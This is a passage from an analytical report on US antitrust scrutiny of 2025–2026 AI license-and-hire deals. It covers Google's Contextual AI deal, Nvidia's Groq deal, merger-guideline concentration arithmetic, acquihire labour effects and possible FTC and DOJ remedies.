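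Damaging internal emails can help to show intent, but the government must also identify the competition that a deal would harm. When the FTC sued over Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, it quoted Mark Zuckerberg as writing that "what we're really buying is time". The FTC still lost at trial. The court rejected its definition of the market, finding that the services offered by Meta (formerly Facebook), TikTok and YouTube had become more alike.

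In *Mergers & Cooptive Acquisitions*, a working paper for the American Antitrust Institute, Kazimirov (2025) suggests using circumstantial evidence when there are no such emails. The table compares Kazimirov's reading of Google's Character.AI deal with what is known about Contextual AI.

| Evidence | Character.AI | Contextual AI |
|---|---|---|
| License | Non-exclusive | Undisclosed, probably non-exclusive |
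| Price | About 2.5 times the startup's valuation | 13 to 16 percent of PitchBook's 2024 estimate |
| Discontinued products | It stopped trying to build its own leading models | None announced |
| Benefit to Google | Possibly better AI models, but hard to measure | Unknown |

A high price can mean that the buyer paid extra to remove a future competitor. Google's payment to Contextual AI shows no sign of this, although it covered only a license and some of the staff. Kazimirov considers the evidence ambiguous even for Character.AI, where there was more reason to suspect this motive.

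### Contextual AI's rivals

Google and Contextual AI competed. Google sold Vertex AI Search, which let businesses build search and question-answering systems for their own documents. In October 2025 it launched Gemini Enterprise, which lets employees ask questions about their company's information. Google also supplied Contextual AI with its cloud service and Gemini models.

But customers had many other choices. Glean and Cohere were selling to businesses on a much larger scale than most startups of their age. Amazon and Microsoft offered tools for building RAG systems through their cloud services. Companies could also build their own from freely available software. Even if Contextual AI had shut down, businesses would still have had at least five large or well-funded suppliers, including Google.

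The agencies' 2023 merger guidelines offer a way to estimate the effect. They measure concentration by squaring each company's market share and adding up the results. Combining two companies raises this total by twice the product of their shares:

increase = 2 × a × b

Here a and b are the two companies' market shares in percent. Under the guidelines, a merger is presumed harmful only if the increase is more than 100 and either the market is already concentrated or the merged company is large. If Google had 20 percent of the market and Contextual AI had 1 percent, the increase would be 2 × 20 × 1, or 40. Contextual AI would need a share of more than 2.5 percent for the increase to pass 100.

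These shares are invented, because Contextual AI did not publish its revenue. The calculation also assumes that Google took over the startup's sales, but Contextual AI kept its customers. The agencies can prove harm without the presumption, but they would need direct evidence, for example that customers had used one company's offers to get a better price from the other.

The government could try to define a narrower market, such as systems accurate enough for engineers working with complicated technical documents. Qualcomm's first prototypes failed at this job, which suggests that not every RAG system can do it. Contextual AI might have been an important supplier in such a market. It remains a supplier, so the harm would come later, if its product stopped improving because the researchers had left.

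The best argument against the deal is probably that losing one independent research group could slow progress a little. But other groups were also making rapid progress on reading documents and querying databases, so it would be difficult to show that the loss was substantial.

The guidelines also allow the agencies to examine a series of acquisitions together. Google's three deals involved companion chatbots, coding software and document search, so their combined effect on any one product market is small. In *2023 Merger Guidelines and High Tech Merger Enforcement*, Snyder (2026) counted 41 transactions by five major technology companies after the guidelines appeared and found that the agencies had not filed a Section 7 case to block any of them.

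### Competition for researchers

Google's deals are more alike as ways of hiring AI researchers. WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) quotes Meador's warning that companies may acquire talent "not to utilize it productively but to preempt rivals" from getting it. Meador compared this to buying a product to kill it, with skilled labor as the product.

For this to work, a company has to keep enough scarce people away from its rivals for long enough to matter. Christopher Stanton, a Harvard economist on the panel that McKee and Alhorr describe, cited data that cast doubt on the idea. People who join a company through an acquihire are about 25 percent more likely to leave in a given year than direct hires. If 10 percent of direct hires left each year, for example, about 12.5 percent of acquihired staff would leave.

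Fridman cites research by Seitz and Lehmann (2026), which found that acquihired employees are more likely to stay when a buyer takes the whole team. This and the previous finding can both be true, since people who arrive as a team may leave less often than other acquihired staff but more often than direct hires. Neither finding shows why a buyer wanted them. AI also changes so quickly that even a year's delay could hurt a rival.

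The Contextual AI deal shows little sign of hoarding. Losing more than 20 researchers is significant for a startup, but many people know how to build retrieval systems, and the main ideas are public. The deal would look worse if Google had left the group with nothing useful to do, but no report describes the group's work, so outsiders can't check.

A related worry is that fewer employers will compete for researchers. Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke, whose work both Fridman and Haekens cite, argue that a company can use acquihires to remove a competing employer and then pay researchers less. Suppose a researcher is worth $5 million a year to Google, $4 million to a startup and $3 million to the next-best employer. While the startup is bidding, Google has to offer slightly more than $4 million. If the startup disappears, slightly more than $3 million is enough.

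Laura-Lucia Richter, who works for Google, told the panel that the theory that such deals hold down researchers' pay by removing a competing employer is hard to reconcile with complaints about how much AI researchers earn. High pay doesn't disprove the theory, because it could still be lower than it would be with more bidders. But OpenAI and Anthropic were hiring senior people away from Google within weeks of the Contextual AI deal, so removing one much smaller employer is unlikely to have lowered what Google had to pay. Contextual AI can also still hire researchers if it can afford them.

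### What investors, researchers and users might gain

Defenders of these deals usually argue that they let people and ideas move to where they will be most useful. A small team may have a good method but lack the computing power and customers to put it to wide use. Contextual AI sold to a limited number of businesses, while the Gemini app has hundreds of millions of users. If Kiela's group made Gemini better at using documents, far more people would benefit than the startup could have reached. Stanton said academic studies have found that technology acquisitions spread new products more widely, although those studies did not examine this deal.

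Richter argued that license-and-hire deals release employees from non-compete agreements, which forbid them to work for a competitor. This was probably a small benefit to the researchers hired from Contextual AI, because California generally doesn't enforce such agreements. They may have benefited more from avoiding a dispute about trade secrets.

Investors get some of their money back and can put it into other startups. Stanton and Quillian warned that stricter enforcement could discourage investment by making it harder to predict how a startup could pay its investors. According to MLex (2026), Meador replied that startups can also go public or sell to companies that do not dominate the market. Meador added that if everyone expects to sell to a dominant company, investors will favor ideas that suit that company over ideas that might replace it.

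Both effects are plausible but unlikely to be large here. Alphabet's payment would at best have roughly returned investors' money, so it gives future investors little encouragement beyond the hope of avoiding a loss. The deal could also discourage people from joining startups if they expect the founders to leave without them. Stanton expects employment contracts to adapt by giving staff more protection in such deals.

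### What the Sherman Act could add

The government could avoid the argument about assets by using Sections 1 and 2 of the Sherman Act, neither of which requires an acquisition. Section 1 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Section 2 forbids monopolization and attempts at it, as Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) explains.

Google and Contextual AI clearly had an agreement, but the government would still have to show that it harmed competition. Quillian thought this would be difficult under Section 1 because the harms are speculative. The case would be much stronger if Contextual AI had secretly promised to stop competing with Google or to refuse licenses to Google's rivals, but there is no evidence that it did either.

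Under Section 2, the government would need to connect the deal to a monopoly that Google has or is close to getting. In the 2001 Microsoft case, a federal appeals court accepted that a web browser could threaten Microsoft's control of operating systems, even though the two were different products. Someone could similarly argue that AI answers threaten Google's search business. But Contextual AI was not much of a threat to web search, because it answered questions from companies' private documents.

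### Remedies after the staff have moved

If the government won, it would have trouble undoing the deal. The usual remedy for an illegal merger is to make the buyer sell what it bought, but a court can't sell Kiela's group or order its members back to Contextual AI. *Mergers and Cooptive Acquisitions* (Kazimirov 2026), the published version of the earlier working paper, concludes that agencies can't use injunctions to restrict employees' movement even when harm is very likely.

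A court could make it easier for the researchers to leave Google. A 2019 order set a partial precedent by barring Disney from interfering when the buyer of its divested business tried to hire certain employees. A court might similarly stop Google from taking back bonuses or canceling promised pay if the researchers returned to Contextual AI or joined one of its competitors. The researchers would still have to want to leave, and their new employer would have to be able to afford them.

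Canceling Google's license would probably achieve less. The researchers would still know how the technology works, and Google has its own models and search tools. If Contextual AI had to return the fee, the remedy could also damage the startup more than the deal had, because it may already have paid much of the money to its shareholders.

The agencies could instead ask for an order requiring Google to notify them before its next license-and-hire deal, even if the filing rules did not apply. That would give them a chance to act while the staff were still at that startup, but it would not restore Contextual AI's research team.

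## What US antitrust agencies and senators have done

US agencies have reportedly opened inquiries into at least four license-and-hire deals since 2024. There is no public record of a lawsuit or a fine over any of them.

In May 2025, Bloomberg reported that the Justice Department was investigating Google's deal with Character.AI, which the companies had announced more than nine months earlier. Three Democratic senators wrote to the FTC and the Justice Department on February 4, 2026, that the department was still looking into the deal (Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal, 2026). They said it was examining whether Google had violated antitrust law and whether the companies had chosen the deal's structure to avoid review.

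The outcome of the inquiry is unknown. The senators' letter is the latest clear account of it, and the department may have since closed it without saying so, as it doesn't have to announce when it closes an inquiry. Character.AI's bankruptcy has made the case less useful to pursue, because a court could still penalize Google but could no longer restore an independent Character.AI as a competitor.

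### Guidance that the FTC considered

The FTC's leaders began to speak publicly about these deals in January 2026. On January 15, Commissioner Mark Meador warned companies against using "creative deal structures" to avoid notifying the agencies, according to Bloomberg Law. The next day, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told Bloomberg Television that the agency was "beginning to examine these acqui-hires" to make sure they were not a way around merger review (Bloomberg, *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says*, 2026).

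WilmerHale also quotes Ferguson as saying that the FTC was "determining whether we need to promulgate additional guidance here in the coming months". He said that no "one-size-fits-all rule" could define when companies must report such a deal. The law firm Proskauer quotes a similar remark, that the FTC "wouldn't be setting acqui-hire rules generally". Ferguson therefore seems to have been considering advice on how the existing rules apply, with the agency still judging each deal separately.

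Another law firm, Mintz (2026), wrote in February that there had been little public guidance or litigation about AI acquihires. It was also unsure whether closer scrutiny would lead to formal action, given the Trump administration's generally deregulatory approach to AI.

The FTC does not appear to have issued the guidance since then. In a review of the first half of 2026, the law firm Goodwin still described the legal question as unsettled.

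The agencies came closest to a rule change in March, when the FTC asked the public how to improve the merger filing rules after a Texas court threw out the newer filing form. Ferguson named acquihires as one of several concerns, according to *US FTC seeks input on HSR rule post-vacatur; chair flags acqui-hires* (Fortes, 2026). To change the rules, the FTC would normally still have to publish a proposed text, take comments on it and adopt a final version, and there is no record of a proposed text on license-and-hire deals.

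There is also no record of a bill in Congress aimed at these deals. The legislation the senators cited in their February letter concerns competition for the Pentagon's AI and cloud contracts.

### Six deals in one letter

The senators' letter of February 4 followed up on one that Wyden, Warren and Senator Peter Welch had sent the agencies about the practice in July 2024. In the new letter, Warren and colleagues named six deals and asked the agencies to block or reverse any that broke antitrust law.

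| Deal | Made public | Reported US inquiry | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | March 2024 | FTC, reported June 2024 | Outcome unknown |
| Amazon and Adept | June 2024 | FTC, informal, reported July 2024 | Outcome unknown |
| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | DOJ, reported May 2025 | Open in February 2026, according to the senators |
| Meta and Scale AI | June 2025 | None known | |
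| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | None known | |
| Nvidia and Groq | December 2025 | DOJ, reported September 2026 | Open in September 2026 |

The senators credited their 2024 letter with prompting the FTC's inquiry into Amazon and Adept. CNBC reported the inquiry five days after the letter, which is consistent with their claim, but the FTC could already have been interested.

Meta's deal with Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models, differs from the other five because Meta bought part of the company. It paid more than $14 billion for a 49 percent stake and hired the chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Section 7 covers purchases of stock, so the government could challenge the deal without first arguing that know-how or a license is an asset.

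Scale AI is also the senators' best example of harm to the startup. Within weeks of its deal, it cut 200 employees and ended work with 500 contractors. Google, its largest customer, left because it now regarded Scale AI as part of a competitor. Contextual AI may be less likely to lose customers this way, since Google is not known to have taken a stake in it. But a customer that competes with Google might still worry about Contextual AI's connection to it.

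The senators overstated two points. They wrote that Ferguson had announced an investigation of big technology companies' acquihires, but he had said only that the FTC was beginning to examine them. They also quoted Rule 801.90, the rule against avoidance devices, but replaced its reference to the HSR Act with "[antitrust law]", which makes a rule about merger filings look like one about antitrust law in general.

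### Statements by officials in March 2026

Gail Slater, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division and one of the two people the senators had written to, left later in February. Bloomberg's *DOJ Antitrust Boss Quit as White House Sought Ouster* reported that the White House had asked for her resignation. Omeed Assefi became acting head.

On March 18 Assefi made the department's strongest statement so far. He told Reuters that conduct that seemed aimed at getting around merger review was "more of a red flag to me" than a deal that had gone through the process. He argued that companies had little to fear from filing, because the department could end its review early if a deal raised no concerns. He declined to discuss particular companies.

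A red flag is a reason to look more closely, and Assefi did not say license-and-hire deals were illegal. His advice also had limited relevance to Google's deal with Contextual AI, which was too small to need a filing however the companies arranged it.

The FTC's top antitrust official went further on March 26, saying that these deals appeared designed solely to avoid merger reporting (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*). Proving that motive would not be enough under Rule 801.90, because the deal would also have to be an acquisition in substance. The official was speaking generally, and buyers have other reasons for choosing this structure.

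### Who leads the agencies now

Assefi held the post for only about four months. In June, Attorney General Todd Blanche put Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward in charge of the antitrust division, according to a Reuters item by Rajan, who relied on the news site MLex. The Justice Department's profile, *Omeed A. Assefi*, now describes him as a former acting head.

Woodward's arrival seems to have made lawsuits less likely. *Merger Suits Stall Under DOJ Boss Who Opposes Blocking Deals* (Sisco and Nylen, 2026) described a slowdown in merger cases about three weeks after he took over. In September, Woodward defended political appointees' role in antitrust enforcement, saying it would be "blatantly unconstitutional" for the department's leaders merely to defer to unelected officials (Law360, *DOJ Official Says Political Appointees Play Antitrust Role*). Career lawyers may therefore investigate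 a deal thoroughly and still not get permission to sue.

President Trump has nominated Adam Candeub to lead the division permanently. The Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on his nomination on August 5 (Grassley, 2026, *Grassley Opens Senate Judiciary Committee Hearing on Antitrust AAG, Judges and Commissioner Nominees*). There is no record of a confirmation vote, so Woodward was probably still in charge in early December.

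The FTC has been more stable. Ferguson, who raised the idea of guidance, was still leading the agency in late June, almost three months after the request for comment. *FTC chair leads with singular authority as he steers agency in new directions* (Vasant and Swift, 2026) profiled him at that time.

### Nvidia's deal with Groq

Nvidia sells most of the chips that companies use to train and run AI models. Groq designed chips for inference, which is running a model after it has been trained. On December 24, 2025, the two announced that Nvidia would take a non-exclusive license to Groq's chip technology and hire several of its leaders, including founder and chief executive Jonathan Ross and president Sunny Madra. Groq remained a separate company.

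Reports differ on the price of Nvidia's deal with Groq. In a letter to Nvidia, Warren and Blumenthal (2026) put it at $20 billion, as did most early coverage. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) puts it at $17 billion. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal to...* suggests that the higher figure might include the cost of hiring Groq's staff, but nobody has confirmed this. The difference doesn't matter under the filing rules, because either price was more than 130 times the threshold in force when the companies announced the deal.

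Warren and Blumenthal sent their letter on March 19, the day after Assefi's interview. They asked Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, to explain the deal's structure by April 3. Warren's office called this an investigation, but two senators acting alone can't compel a company to answer.

Their argument about competition was more specific than anything in the February letter. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren, Blumenthal Question Whether NVIDIA’s $20 Billion Groq Deal is Attempt to...* (2026) set it out in four points:

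- Nvidia already controlled about 90 percent of the market for graphics processors, the main chips for AI, and Groq's inference chips used less energy.
- OpenAI had reportedly considered Groq's chips for some of its work. The talks ended after the deal, and OpenAI agreed to buy more from Nvidia.
- On March 16, less than three months after the deal, Nvidia announced an inference processor that used Groq's technology.
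- The license was non-exclusive, but other companies would find Groq's technology less valuable now that the people who improved it had left.

The senators' last point is their best argument against the usual defense of a non-exclusive license. Other chip makers may still license Groq's existing designs, but chip designs quickly become outdated, and Nvidia has the people most likely to produce the next ones. The same reasoning applies less strongly to Contextual AI's software, because its product team stayed and it can use other companies' models.

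The OpenAI talks are also the kind of evidence that merger cases need, because they involve a specific customer that might have used one supplier to bargain with another. But the senators relied on press reports, and OpenAI may have had other reasons for dropping the talks, such as doubts about whether Groq could supply enough chips.

### The Justice Department's inquiry into Nvidia

On September 9, 2026, the New York Times reported that the Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia had structured its deal with Groq to avoid antitrust scrutiny. The Times cited two people familiar with the matter, according to Reuters. The department had opened the inquiry soon after the December announcement and had sent Nvidia a formal request for information. Techzine's *U.S. investigates Nvidia’s acqui-hire of Groq* says that Bloomberg also reported the inquiry and that Nvidia and Groq had not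 filed the deal for review.

A formal request shows that the department was actively gathering evidence, but it doesn't mean officials had concluded that Nvidia broke the law.

If the Times is right about the dates, the department was already investigating Nvidia when Assefi talked about red flags and when the senators wrote to Huang. The senators' February letter therefore can't have prompted the inquiry unless the department took more than a month to start it, which would conflict with the Times's description of the response as prompt.

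Nvidia publicly defended the deal, calling the Groq story "a prime example of the American system working as designed" and saying that the deal promoted innovation, rewarded entrepreneurs and benefited consumers. The Next Web points out that this defends the result but doesn't address whether Nvidia structured the deal to avoid review. Nvidia's lawyers would presumably add that the license is non-exclusive, that Groq still exists and that engineers may work where they like.

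The Next Web also says the case may be hard to prove because antitrust law generally looks at whether control of a company has changed hands. US law covers more than changes of control, but the government would still have to show that Nvidia acquired shares or assets.

Nvidia's other deals could help the government show that it chose this structure to avoid a filing. Nvidia licensed technology from Enfabrica, which makes systems for connecting AI chips, in September 2025. It later agreed to pay $6 billion to license technology from the AI developer Poolside and hired 109 of its staff, according to The Next Web. A company that repeatedly uses the same structure has probably considered its advantages, including that it requires no filing. But Nvidia could answer that in each case it wanted the engineers and technology without the rest of the business.

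### Why a fine was likelier than a reversal

According to the Times, the department could seek a fine but was unlikely to try to unwind the deal. The coverage includes no explanation, but several reasons are likely. A court can't order Ross and his colleagues to return to Groq. Nvidia has already put Groq's technology into a product. Groq has started to rebuild without its former leaders and has been raising $650 million to do so. The department's leadership was also reluctant to block mergers that had not yet closed, and undoing a finished deal is harder.

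The inquiry, as the Times described it, is also about avoiding review. The usual penalty for that is a sum for each day of the violation, which the government has to obtain through a court or a settlement. In the recent case against Edwards Lifesciences, the maximum was $53,088 a day for each company. If the violation in Nvidia's case began on the day of the announcement and continued until December 5, 2026, it would have lasted 346 days:

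346 × $53,088 = about $18.4 million for each company

That is about 0.1 percent of $17 billion, and settlements tend to be much lower than the maximum. For a company of Nvidia's size, such a fine would be a small price for closing immediately and would do little to discourage similar deals. A requirement to report such deals in future would matter much more.

The latest reports of the inquiry, from September, describe it as open and mention no lawsuit, settlement or decision to drop the case. It was probably still open in early December, since an agreement with Nvidia would have been major news.

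### No known action on Contextual AI

There is no record that the FTC, the DOJ or any other authority has examined the Contextual AI deal. The senators' two 2026 letters and the March statements by Assefi and the FTC officials all came before the deal became public.

The lack of a publicly reported inquiry is weak evidence that no one is investigating the deal. The press learned of the Character.AI inquiry more than nine months after that company's deal, and of the Nvidia inquiry more than eight months after Nvidia's. By early December, only about six and a half months had passed since the first reports about Contextual AI. Still, the agencies have limited staff and much larger deals to examine, and a payment of $80 million to $100 million gives them little reason to start with this one.

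### What a finding against Nvidia would mean for Google

Nvidia paid Groq between 170 and 250 times what Google paid Contextual AI, depending on which reports are right. The effect of a finding against Nvidia would depend on what the finding was.

If Nvidia had to accept that it should have reported the Groq deal, this would mostly affect Google's deals other than the one with Contextual AI. Google's payments for Windsurf and Character.AI were both far above the filing threshold, and so was the price of more than $1.5 billion that it was discussing with Mechanize in August. Google's lawyers would have to consider filing before closing a deal of that kind, which would make it much slower.

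The Contextual AI deal would still have been too small to require a filing, and a case about Groq's chips would not provide evidence that the deal was worth more.

Section 7 has no minimum deal size, so a ruling under it could apply to the Contextual AI deal. If a court held that Nvidia had acquired assets by licensing Groq's technology and hiring its leaders, Google would find it harder to argue that it had acquired nothing. The government would still have to prove harm to competition, and the two cases are very different on that point.

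The merger guidelines' measure of concentration shows how different. For a buyer with 90 percent of a market, the increase passes 100 if the startup has just 0.6 percent:

2 × 90 × 0.6 = 108

If the buyer has 20 percent of the market, as assumed for Google in the earlier example, the startup needs more than 2.5 percent. Nvidia's 90 percent is its share of graphics processors, so the comparison works only if a court puts Groq's chips in the same market. But Nvidia is plainly dominant in its business, while Google was one of several large suppliers of tools for searching company documents.

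Judging by earlier cases about avoiding a filing, which all ended in settlements, a settlement is more likely than either ruling. It would bind only the companies that signed it, and Nvidia could deny wrongdoing, as Edwards did. Other companies would learn what the department objected to, but no court would have decided whether licensing technology and hiring a group of employees together count as an acquisition. If the department dropped the inquiry instead, Google would gain little legal protection, because either agency could still sue over another deal.
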